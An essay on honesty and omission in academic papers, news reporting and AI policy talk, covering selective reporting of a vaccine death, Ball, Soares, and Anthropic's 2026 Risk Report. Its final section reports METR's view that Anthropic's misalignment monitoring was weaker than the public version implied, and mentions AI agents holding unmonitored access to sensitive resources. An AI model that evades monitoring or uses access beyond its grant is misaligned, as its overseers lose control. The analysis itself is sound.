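Brown believed his paper's findings but complained that he had asked the less useful question. Philosophers disagree about whether researchers need to believe their findings at all. In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, an article in the philosophy journal Ergo, Buckwalter (2023) argues that they do. The norm covers a paper's central claims and what the authors say about their evidence, their methods and other people's views. It does not cover every sentence, since authors often assume something for the sake of argument.

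Buckwalter argues that people form beliefs in response to evidence, so claims that authors believe are somewhat more likely to be true than claims they merely find interesting. The norm that authors should believe what they publish also discourages hoaxes and lets readers accept much that they cannot check. Researchers leave much of their work out of their papers, and their colleagues have to trust that nothing important is missing.

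The philosopher Alexandra Plakias disagrees. One of her examples is a "Doubtful Graduate" who publishes an argument against a popular view while suspecting that the view is correct and that some of the evidence against it is false. Other researchers might still learn from the paper. She also worries that the norm penalizes people with high standards of evidence, who believe less and would therefore publish less. Buckwalter replies that authors can address both points by weakening their claims. The graduate can write that certain evidence counts against the view without calling the view false, and a cautious physicist can write that the evidence "strongly suggests" what a bolder one would state outright.

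Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright would drop the norm that researchers in general must believe their public claims. They cite the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in 1907 and 1908 that X-rays and gamma rays consist of material particles, and wrote that this was "almost surely" so. His letters suggest that he considered the theory only the best model available and thought he had "no right to claim more". Buckwalter takes this remark as a sign that Bragg accepted the norm, and notes that Bragg hedged in at least some publications. But "almost surely" is much stronger than what Bragg told his correspondents, so the example still counts against Buckwalter if physics benefited from Bragg's boldness.

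The norm is harder to apply to papers with hundreds or thousands of authors, because someone will probably disagree with something. Buckwalter suggests that authors weaken the central claims until everyone accepts them, but he allows that the norm may matter less as the number of authors grows. Brown and his seven co-authors agreed on their findings but not on what was wrong with the paper. In a letter to Nature, Brown, Clements and colleagues (2023) defended the methods as appropriate to the paper's purpose, and Brown's co-authors added that they had not known of his perspective and did not share it.

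Even if Plakias, Dang and Bright are right about journals, their arguments apply less well to articles for the public. A specialist who reads the Doubtful Graduate's paper can examine the argument without caring what its author thinks, and will probably read replies to it. She also knows that researchers hold some things constant to measure others. Newspaper readers usually see only one article, often want to know what to do, and rely on the scientist's judgement because they can't assess the evidence. If the scientist presents a conclusion she doubts, they may act on it.

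The two audiences overlap, since reporters write about journal papers, and Nature sent journalists a summary of Brown's study before it came out. But authors can speak differently to a reporter, as Brown did when he talked about clearing vegetation. Similarly, an engineer in the columnist's town could publish a study of how heavier rain raises the risk of a dam failing, assuming that the wall stays in its present condition. Her colleagues would understand that she had not assessed the wall. If she gave the same figure in the local newspaper, neighbours would take it for the whole risk. If she thought the seepage was more dangerous than the rain, she would need to tell them, even though she had good reason to leave it out of her study.

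## Accurate news reports that mislead

In January 2021 the Chicago Tribune republished a South Florida Sun Sentinel story under a headline that began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and added that the CDC was investigating why. The headline was true, and the reporters noted in the article that nobody had found a connection between the vaccine and the death. But nearly 54 million US Facebook users saw the link in the first three months of the year, more than saw any other, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021). Most of them probably read only the headline.

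The doctor, Gregory Michael, died of a disorder that can cause internal bleeding. In April an official at the medical examiner's office told reporters that his death counted as natural and that there was "no medical certainty" that the shot had caused the disorder, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. But the examiners had found no infection or cancer that would explain the disorder, and they thought vaccination probably could trigger it, although this is hard to prove in any one case, according to Cetoute (2021) in the Miami Herald. The headline therefore hinted at a cause that had been neither proven nor disproved.

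Readers who assume, as Grice would expect, that the headline mentions the vaccine because it is relevant will conclude that it probably killed Michael. They may be right. The more harmful conclusion is that the vaccine is dangerous for people like them, which would not follow even if it did kill him. The headline left out how many healthy people had received the vaccine and were fine. Suppose ten million people have had it, and one in 10,000 of them would die of something else in any two-week period. About 1,000 will then die within two weeks of their shot for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. A newspaper could accurately report one of these deaths every day for more than two years.

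Several Facebook accounts that regularly cast doubt on vaccines shared the Tribune link. If their owners did so to make vaccines look deadly, they were paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The newspapers may only have been careless, since a federal investigation into a doctor's death is newsworthy.

### Measuring the effect of headlines

In a May 2024 study in Science, Jennifer Allen and David Rand of MIT and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania estimated how much stories like this one discouraged Americans from getting the vaccines. They reasoned that a story has to be both widely seen and persuasive to change what many people do, so they measured exposure and persuasion separately and then combined them.

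VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two online experiments that measured persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and reported before and after how willing they were to get vaccinated. Seeing a single debunked claim lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The second experiment repeated this with 10,122 Americans and 90 widely shared articles. Other people rated each headline for how surprising, plausible and familiar it was, which party it favoured, and how far it suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Only suggested harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. Once the researchers accounted for suggested harm, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

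To measure exposure, they used Facebook's figures on 13,206 links about the vaccines from the first three months of 2021. They predicted how persuasive each link was by extrapolating from the experiments, using human raters and language-processing software, and weighted each prediction by the link's number of views.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Facebook had about 233 million US users, so the average user saw 0.037 flagged links. At 1.5 points each, that would lower vaccination intentions by about 0.06 points. The researchers' estimate, which treats each link separately, was 0.05 points, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's centre for infectious disease research. For unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccines, they estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.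 A flagged link lowered intentions more per view, but people saw the unflagged ones hundreds of millions of times. The story about Michael alone received 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links together, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

The ratio of 46 compares flagged stories with unflagged ones, and some unflagged stories may have been false because fact-checkers cannot check everything. Others may have been accurate, fair reports of bad news. Facebook also deliberately showed flagged links to fewer people, which may be one reason so few saw them. The low figure for flagged links could therefore mean that fact-checking worked, and that false claims would have done far more harm without it. The data also covered only links. Including videos, photos and plain text posts would add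 to the total harm, and would make the ratio smaller if false claims spread mainly in those forms.

The total is also less certain than the experiments behind it. Participants read a headline the researchers showed them and answered questions straight away, while Facebook users scroll past headlines, forget them, and see others that reassure them. If a second frightening story adds less to someone's doubts than the first, adding up the effect of every view gives too high a figure. The researchers also measured intentions to vaccinate, not vaccinations. A fall of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million users is about 5.3 million people, but their exploratory estimate was that up to 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated without these stories.

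Each view has a modest effect. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from other experiments that misinformation has a small average effect on people's intentions, which is consistent with the 1.5 points. Even if the estimated total is several times too high, one accurate headline that reached a fifth of Facebook's American users could easily have mattered more than a false one that hardly anybody saw.

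Rand advises journalists to ask whether a headline is likely to give people inaccurate perceptions, as well as whether it is false. This applies the reasonable-reader test to the part of the article that most people see. "CDC investigates doctor's death after vaccine; no link found so far" would have passed or nearly passed, though it would have drawn fewer clicks.

Facebook also published its data selectively. In August 2021 it released a report on its most viewed posts from April to June. Two days later The New York Times revealed that the company had prepared a similar report for January to March, in which the story about Michael ranked first, but had shelved it because executives feared it would make the company look bad. A spokesperson said the company had wanted to make "key fixes" first, but conceded that the criticism was "not unfair", and Facebook released the report. Until the Times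 story, the public had accurate figures for one quarter but did not know that the company had withheld those for the previous one.

### Six heads out of twelve

The effect of such choices can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose a coin is initially equally likely to be fair or biased so that it lands heads two times in three. Someone flips it twelve times and gets six heads and six tails.

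The biased coin is 2/3 ÷ 1/2 = 4/3 times as likely as the fair one to produce a head, and 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3 times as likely to produce a tail. A reader who sees the whole record multiplies these together:

odds of bias = (4/3)⁶ × (2/3)⁶ ≈ 5.62 × 0.088 ≈ 0.49

Odds of 0.49 to 1 are a probability of 0.49 ÷ 1.49, or 33%. The record makes it more likely that the coin is fair.

Now suppose the reader learns only about the six heads. Her odds are 5.62 to 1, a probability of 85%. Those six flips really happened and her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the flips someone chose to report are the whole record.

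Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives a similar puzzle. A coin leans towards either heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky notes that the probability that the coin leans towards heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, works out two cases. If the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, the probability is 89%. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%.

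Davis concludes that selection does not mislead someone who knows how it works. In the example with twelve flips, a reader who knows that the writer mentions every head and no tails can infer the six tails and calculate a 33% chance of bias. But she also has to know how many flips there were. With six heads, the chance of bias is 71% if there were eight flips and 2% if there were twenty. The headline about Michael also left out the total, reporting only one death.

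A reader can know exactly how a writer selects results and still be unable to work out what he left out. Suppose the writer has room for six flips and will print six heads whenever he has them. The reader knows this, and knows that there were twelve flips. She can conclude only that at least six were heads, which happens 93% of the time with the biased coin and 61% of the time with the fair one. Her estimate that the coin is biased should therefore be 0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.61), or 60%. That is the best estimate she can make, but the full record would have led her to 33%.

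News about rare deaths after vaccination is an extreme case of accurate reporting that can mislead, because an editor looking for a striking death will find one whether or not the vaccine is safe. A reader who understood this would learn almost nothing about the vaccine's risks from a single headline.

Readers often can't find out how a writer chose which facts to report. The writer may conceal it, or may not notice that he finds some facts more interesting than others. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will include about 100 tails, and a trusted reporter could convince people that the coin nearly always lands tails by reporting only those. Comparing reporters helps if only one of them is selective, but much less if they all face the same pressures, as newspapers competing for clicks do. In March 2021, NPR found that on almost half the days of the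 year so far, a story about someone dying after being vaccinated had been among the most popular vaccine articles on social media.

As a partial remedy, Davis suggests that writers disclose their filter. In his words, "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". This is the weak form of the duty that advocates of candour propose. One reader of his essay listed some political subjects they avoid, but added that such a list goes out of date whenever a new subject becomes controversial, which is just when it is most awkward to announce that you won't discuss it.

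If a source doesn't disclose its rules, readers have to infer them from its behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Bounded Distrust* that readers can learn a lot even from a source they don't trust, if they know its incentives and what it would lose by lying, but he calls this a difficult skill. Yudkowsky warns against a lazy version of this skill, which dismisses every unwelcome fact because an opponent selected it. People who already know the best arguments for their own side have no reason to think they are missing others, so the opponent's fact should still count.

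### Alexander's claim that the media rarely lie

In *The Media Very Rarely Lies* (2022), Scott Alexander argued that news organizations seldom make up facts. He thinks nearly all misleading news comes from reporting true facts while ignoring others that contradict them or put them in context, and that this applies to the conspiracy site Infowars as well as The New York Times. Readers sent him articles they considered plain lies, and he answered them a week later in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*.

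Some of the examples fit Alexander's account well. In early 2020 several mainstream outlets reassured readers that flu had killed far more people than the coronavirus, which was true at the time but, he says, an idiotic way to think about a new epidemic. The website The Daily Sceptic reported a real poll in which 7.9% of people said someone in their household had died from a Covid vaccine, more than twice as many as reported a death from Covid. The result implied several million vaccine deaths, which doctors and morgues could hardly have missed, and Alexander guesses that people misunderstood the question.

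Before the Iraq war, The New York Times reported that a defector, Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, said he had worked on secret weapons facilities, and that government experts thought his information reliable. Later reporting suggested that al-Haideri had lied, perhaps to get an American visa. Alexander counts this as deceiving people without making anything up, because the newspaper accurately reported what the defector and the experts told it, but readers still ended up believing a lie.

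Alexander's defence is weakest on Infowars. After the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook primary school in Connecticut, the site published an article headed "FBI Says No One Killed At Sandy Hook". The FBI's crime statistics listed no murders there that year, apparently because they drew on local police reports and the state police had handled the case. Alexander calls the article "deceptive and repugnant" but maintains that Infowars did not make up facts. However, the FBI had never said that nobody died, so the headline was false, and adding context would not have made it true. The same applies to the wider claim that the bereaved parents were actors, for which courts ordered the site's owner, Alex Jones, to pay more than a billion dollars in damages.

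Alexander judges whether a publisher lied by whether it invented evidence. But someone can point to a genuine document and still lie about what it shows, so whether Infowars lied depends on whether its writers believed their conclusions. Alexander thinks they did, because they are conspiracy theorists who find small oddities suspicious, but we can't tell from the articles. If he is right, they were sincerely wrong rather than lying, and in most of these cases they did more than leave something out.

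Other readers objected that he had defined lying so narrowly that hardly anyone could be guilty of it, which makes the claim true but trivial. He replied that the claim matters for censorship. People who want to "ban misinformation" imagine that good sources report facts and bad ones invent them, so a censor could tell them apart without using his own opinions. If bad sources mostly present real facts misleadingly, the censor has to judge which facts are important and which studies are sound, and he can get that wrong or abuse it. The story about Michael supports him, since a ban on false statements would not have covered it. Facebook's spokesperson similarly said the story illustrated "just how difficult it is to define misinformation".

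Allen draws a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence. She thinks platforms focus too much on the most blatant falsehoods and should prioritize reviewing content from the people and organizations with the most followers, while balancing this against freedom of expression. She also recommends letting users add corrections and context. Adding context addresses most of Alexander's worry, because readers can judge the note as well as the story. Hiding an accurate report of a death under federal investigation would not address that worry, and it would give people who distrust vaccines good reason to think that someone was hiding deaths from them.

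The claim is also useful to ordinary readers. If a newspaper selects facts but doesn't invent them, readers can rely on each fact and try to guess what is missing. The coin calculations all assume that the six heads really occurred. If the writer might have made some of them up, knowing his filter would help little. This is close to Webber's reason for condemning lies more harshly than misleading statements, though it doesn't help readers who never think about the filter.

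Alexander's evidence is a handful of articles, several of them the first suitable result of an internet search, so it cannot show how often news organizations lie. But critics chose the topics, and often the articles, to prove him wrong, which makes the evidence stronger than it sounds. He later said he had got some details wrong about one of his original examples, a graph that seemed to show a rise in miscarriages after vaccination. He still thought the rise was probably an artefact, but agreed that nobody could entirely rule out a real effect.

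### Accuracy, context and reporters' opinions

Under the ethics code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, journalists should verify information before releasing it, provide context, and take special care not to misrepresent or oversimplify a story when they promote or summarize it. A headline on Facebook does both, so the one about Michael fell short of that standard, although it was accurate. The code is voluntary and the Society does not enforce it, so an editor who ignores it risks little more than criticism.

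Many news organizations also expect reporters to keep their opinions out of the news. Under the Society's code, journalists should avoid conflicts of interest and label advocacy and commentary, but the Society removed the word "objectivity" from the code in 1996. For its first survey, the Worlds of Journalism Study interviewed 1,800 journalists in 18 countries and asked, among other things, whether they let their beliefs and convictions influence their reporting. Journalists across these countries valued impartiality and detachment, but they disagreed more about how strictly to separate facts from opinion.

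Answers to such a question show what journalists aim for, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone succeeds, because a reporter can leave out every opinion and still let her opinions guide whom she calls and which death she writes about. If a writer mentions only the coin tosses that came up heads, readers can conclude that the coin is biased without him saying so.

There are still good reasons for neutrality. Reporters cover many subjects briefly, and the opinion of a reporter who has spent two days on vaccines isn't worth much to readers. People who disagree about politics can use the same report if it doesn't take sides, but they may stop reading, or stop believing accurate facts, once they learn how the reporter votes. Sources may also talk more freely to someone who hasn't publicly taken a position against them. And most readers already know that reporters leave out their own opinions,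 so a reporter's silence about how she votes doesn't mislead them into thinking she has none.

The convention that reporters keep their views to themselves does more harm when those views are about evidence than when they are about politics. After the 2020 election, Fox News accurately reported that Senator Rand Paul claimed there had been statistical fraud in states that Donald Trump lost. The claim rested partly on a sudden jump in Joe Biden's votes in Wisconsin, which probably appeared because Milwaukee, a heavily Democratic city, reported all its absentee ballots at once. A reporter who knows that and prints only the senator's claim may look neutral, but she leaves readers thinking that the matter is more doubtful than she believes it is. Readers know that reporters keep quiet about their politics, but they have much less reason to expect a reporter to keep quiet about having checked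 a claim and found a likely explanation.

The traditional solution is to quote both sides. Yudkowsky describes the same idea in the courts, where the assumption is that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased one, and that together they will produce all the evidence. He thinks this works fairly well when there are exactly two sides, but that many real questions have more, or have answers neither side would think of. Quoting both sides also works only if one of them mentions the missing facts. A grieving family and a federal agency could both comment on Michael's death, but neither had particular reason to mention the people who had received the vaccine and stayed well.

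Reporters can often avoid misleading readers by omission without giving opinions, by reporting their judgement as a finding, with the evidence for it. For example, a report of deaths after vaccination can add that officials have found no link so far and that some deaths will follow any vaccination by chance, which readers can check. Someone's reasons for acting on a small risk are harder to include. Kelsey Piper was free to describe her own preparations in February 2020 because she was openly arguing a case, but a colleague on an ordinary news desk might have had to quote someone else who was stocking up.

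The columnist below the dam cannot use neutrality as an excuse either, because newspapers print columns for their authors' opinions. A news reporter who lived next door and shared her worries could still publish most of what matters. The reporter could photograph the water at the foot of the wall, quote the retired engineer, and ask the county what its inspectors examined. Only her own estimate of the danger would be opinion. If she has moved her mother to higher ground, she also has a personal stake in the story. Under the Society's code, she should avoid such a conflict of interest, for example by passing the story to a colleague, or disclose it if she can't. If she added a line under the article disclosing that she lives below the dam and has moved a relative away, she would satisfy the rule on conflicts and also tell her neighbours what she has done about the risk.

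## Writers and companies on the risks of AI

People read policy blogs for the writer's opinions. Dean Ball, who writes a blog about AI policy, spent five months in the White House in 2025 as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. In an interview that December, he told 80,000 Hours that the arguments he had published for open-source AI were not his main reasons for supporting it. He also said he would bet on some of his beliefs about the future but would not base policy recommendations on them.

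The advocates of candour who criticized MacAskill and Piper objected to both remarks, but an excuse that works for one may not work for the other. The remark about open source concerns unstated reasons, because Ball published his conclusion but withheld some of his reasons for it. The remark about betting concerns unstated beliefs, which readers might want to act on themselves.

### Ball's reasons for defending open source

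Ball uses "open source" loosely to describe AI models that anyone can download, run and adapt. He fears that AI could make a few companies far more powerful than everybody else. He imagines OpenAI being worth $50 trillion, and mentions South Korea, where, as he recalls, about 30 families own companies that account for 60% of the economy. He thinks no company could become so dominant if many people could build and run advanced AI. This worry was part of why he went into the field.

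But in his articles he mostly argued that open source helps innovation and spreads the technology faster. He told 80,000 Hours that these arguments are "also true" and that he chose them to suit the debate at the time. The host, Rob Wiblin, described this approach as saying things that make sense to people.

Ball's readers learned his view on open source but got the wrong idea of why he held it. For many purposes this does no harm, because an argument about innovation is equally good whoever makes it, and a reader who can check it does not need to know its author's motives.

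The harm comes when new evidence or a new policy question arises. Suppose researchers found that open-source models did nothing for innovation. Readers would expect Ball to change his mind, but he probably wouldn't, and an opponent who had spent months refuting the innovation argument would have wasted the effort. Or suppose Congress considered a bill that would slow AI research slightly and stop the largest companies from buying up small rivals. A writer who cared mainly about innovation might oppose it, while one who feared concentrated power might support it. Readers who rely on Ball's judgement need to know which of these concerns matters more to him.

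People who disagreed with Ball about power also could not answer his real argument, because he had not emphasized it. Giving everyone a powerful model gives it to criminals too, and Ball said in the interview that open source might turn out to be "terrible".

Dean Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a team that will shape its policy on advanced AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His fear of a $50 trillion OpenAI is a reason to ask him about the move, but someone who knew only his arguments about innovation would see nothing surprising in it. He may have a good answer, since a person who worries about a company's power can reasonably want to influence how it behaves.

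Ball could have avoided all this by adding a sentence to his articles, such as "I also support open source because I am afraid of a few companies controlling AI." Even if he expected readers to find the fear far-fetched, he could have gone on to make the case about innovation.

### Betting on a belief without legislating on it

Ball had recently written that his speculations might affect his personal decisions, but that he wanted more confidence before they affected his policy recommendations. Wiblin reminded him of this, and found it noble in one way and possibly irresponsible in another. Doctors sometimes recommend a test they would not bother with themselves, often to avoid blame. A patient who asks "What would you do in my place?" wants the doctor to use everything she knows, including hunches she could not defend to a committee.

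Ball answered that he would bet on his view of AI in financial markets, because share prices are easier to predict than the effects of AI agents at large in the world. He does not want to recommend laws that affect millions of people based on a picture of the future in which he is only 60% or 70% confident. He said that even as "emperor of the world" he would hold back from some steps he thinks might be necessary, because he distrusts his own intuitions.

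This is consistent, as an invented example shows. Suppose a law would do 10 units of good if Ball's picture is right and 30 units of harm if it is wrong, because bad laws are hard to repeal. If he is 65% confident, the expected result is

0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −4.

The law is worth recommending only if he is more than 75% confident, since 30 ÷ (10 + 30) = 75%. A bet with equal possible gains and losses is worth making above 50% confidence. At 65%, he should make the bet and oppose the law.

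Ball thinks a mistaken law would do a lot of harm. Nobody knows, for example, how future AI systems will learn new skills on the job. They might simply keep a very long record of what they have seen, or they might change themselves continually, and he thinks these two kinds of system would need quite different rules. He accepts that governments should act early when the problem is well defined. He approves of preparing now for quantum computers to break today's encryption, because mathematicians have very good reason to think they will.

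But the arithmetic depends on what happens without the law. If the law would prevent a disaster that does 100 units of harm, but would do 30 units of harm if it proved unnecessary, it is worth having at any confidence above 30 ÷ (100 + 30), or 23%. Doing nothing also affects millions of people. Wiblin similarly said that governments that wait for certainty may have no time left to act. So Ball's rule is sound for laws that are costly and hard to reverse, but weak for precautions against a catastrophe.

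Ball's argument is also about what to recommend. A writer can tell readers about a belief without recommending a law based on it, just as the doctor in Wiblin's example can prescribe the standard test and still say what she would do herself. Ball largely did this in the interview. He saw an 80% or 90% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, within 20 years. He thought it unlikely that AI would turn on humanity, but feared a future in which most people had little useful work left. He said he was discussing this publicly because people should know that even "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" has such worries.

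His critics accuse him of keeping important beliefs from his audience, but as evidence they cite an interview in which he explained those beliefs. He had also already published his rule about recommendations, which is what the weak form of their proposal requires. They have a stronger case about open source, where he seems to have mentioned his main reason only after the articles came out.

### Soares and the demand for plain speech

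Other people who worry about AI think their colleagues in policy hold back much more than Ball did. In the 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture accused people concerned about AI safety of publicly supporting mild measures while privately believing that much stronger ones were necessary. By the traditional definition, this is usually not lying, because someone who supports a mild measure has not said that it is enough.

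Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, makes a similar demand, but calls failing to meet it cowardice rather than lying. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. He wrote the essay shortly before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To meet his standard, a speaker must plainly name what she sees as the main problem and say how bad she thinks it is. She can do so politely, and can tell a senator that he need not agree.

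Someone who thinks superintelligence may kill everyone fails this test if she tells a politician only that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. Her statement is true, but the politician will assume it describes the danger that worries her most. An employee of an AI company passes if he says that all such companies should shut down and that he is building AI anyway because he expects to do it better than his rivals. Soares thinks this employee's conduct is perhaps a little cowardly but his statement is courageous.

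Soares's evidence about how officials react includes a dinner with an elected official, where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI might wipe out humanity and that this could begin within three years. By trying to sound reasonable, the guests had given the official the impression that informed people worried less than he or she did.

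This was one dinner, and Soares says he cannot share all the details of such occasions, so nobody else can tell how typical it was. He gives more detail about endorsements for his book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Nearly all the well-known people with whom they had a slight personal connection, such as the former central banker Ben Bernanke, responded warmly.

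Soares explains how this evidence was filtered. Few celebrities answered the authors' unsolicited emails, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. But he gave up keeping a complete table of requests, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Endorsing a book also carries much less risk than voting for a law. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none of them had endorsed it publicly when he wrote. Their caution suggests that speaking frankly may be safe in private but still hurt a politician in an election.

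The evidence from legislation is more ambiguous. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded that this advice was wrong because a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that the bill was too mild to be credible, since anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would ask for more than annual reports. In his view, this is why politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz saw the regulation as an obstacle in an ordinary technology race with China.

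Soares concedes that both he and his friend could read the veto as support for what they already thought. When the endorsements arrived, the friend admitted this was "slightly breaking" their picture of what people would accept. The friend still wasn't sure a bolder bill would have done better, because frankness that worked in 2025 might have failed two years earlier.

The history of the next bill gives the friend some support. SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, became law, and Ball says it caused far less controversy. He had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53. But he attributes his change of mind partly to a new kind of AI model that OpenAI released in the meantime, which convinced him that abilities in coding and mathematics would grow fast. The milder bill may have succeeded because of its wording, or because lawmakers had seen another year of progress.

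Some commenters on the essay agreed with Soares about how to speak but doubted the rest of his argument. One pointed out that a speaker can be just as plain about a milder view, such as that humanity faces a real threat to its existence and society should do more about it. The same commenter was not convinced that people should always share their concerns.

Another warned that listeners distrust arguments of the form "this is very unlikely, but the consequences would be enormous", which they hear often and have learned to ignore. Soares replied that speakers who put it this way usually think the danger is substantial, and hurt their cause by pretending otherwise. He added that hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks the chance is small. Readers objected that some educated sceptics put it at around 1%. Soares had left room for exceptions, but the exchange shows how easily a forceful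 speaker can overstate how many experts agree.

A third commenter disliked Soares's advice to treat the danger as obvious, because listeners who don't find it obvious may think the speaker takes them for idiots or doesn't know how unusual his view is. The commenter tries to signal which claims should be easy to accept, such as that AI will matter a great deal, and which need more argument, such as that AI might try to seize people's resources. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners already believe, and said nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

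### When a milder message is honest

Some people give moderate warnings because they have moderate beliefs. Ball complained that the debate divides everyone into worried people who favour regulation and unworried people who oppose it, when a person can expect profound challenges and still think most current proposals premature. A duty of candour would require him to state both views, but not to sound more alarmed.

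Others moderate their message to build a coalition. People who disagree about extinction can agree that companies should report serious accidents, and a campaign that opened with extinction might lose half its members. Such a campaign can still be candid if its supporters remain free to give their own reasons. Soares suggests telling a senator, "until then, we can work together in areas where our interests overlap." The senator then knows that the speaker wants more than the bill contains. The campaign becomes misleading if its leaders train supporters to present a shared reason as their main one when it isn't, which is Ball's lapse on a larger scale.

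A speaker may also fear losing credibility. The Washington Examiner reported in July 2026 that a security expert had dismissed Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI as pure hype (Crilly, 2026, *Security expert*). In October a Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, accused the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time. Both critics could explain the warnings without accepting them as true, since a company may profit from making its product sound powerful.

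Warnings from people who have left a company are harder to dismiss in this way. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic after three years working there and at OpenAI, and posted a resignation letter on X. It received more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different positions on AI to support one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The letter's frankness may not fully explain this response, because other prominent insiders, including Geoffrey Hinton, had warned the public earlier without the same effect. The letter also appeared in a year of well-publicized incidents involving AI systems, which may have made readers and senators more willing to listen.

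None of these episodes lets us compare a frank warning with a moderate one given to similar people. The vaccine experiments made such comparisons, and in the one by Batteux and colleagues, people lost more trust when a confident claim proved wrong than when a cautious one did. That is a reason for someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 20% to say 20%, rather than imply certainty or change the subject. The experiments are weaker evidence of how people will react over decades to a warning that may never be clearly confirmed or refuted.

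### What Anthropic published and what METR saw

Unlike Ball or Soares, a company has evidence about its own models that nobody outside can obtain. It also has an interest in seeming safe to regulators and impressive to customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models is low. It includes a list of limitations and an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models.

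METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced AI, read the internal version of Anthropic's report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part about misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. But they called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

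Anthropic's public statement was about monitoring, and so were the examples it withheld, so leaving them out was much closer to a half-truth than to a pure omission. A careful reader of the public version would have thought the monitoring better than METR did. The review does not establish that Anthropic intended this. There can also be good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing how a monitoring system failed may help someone evade it. Even then, a company can keep the details secret and say publicly that the unpublished examples make the monitoring look worse.

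The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly because the models had limited abilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have been right that the risk was low. But a reader who credited good monitoring would expect the risk to stay low as the models improved, while by METR's reasoning it might not. As with Ball's articles on open source, people who believed a correct conclusion for the wrong reasons could then draw wrong conclusions from it.

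Anthropic disclosed some unflattering information. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several embarrassing episodes from the public version, including one in which AI agents had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact METR's review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

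A smaller example is a sentence about the speed of research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

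Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess, so it was not a lie. But a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" will naturally imagine 1.3 or 1.5, because someone whose estimate was 1.97 would normally say "about two", the wording METR suggested. The sentence also sounded more certain than Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

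On the same day in November, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Most of the study team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year before, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

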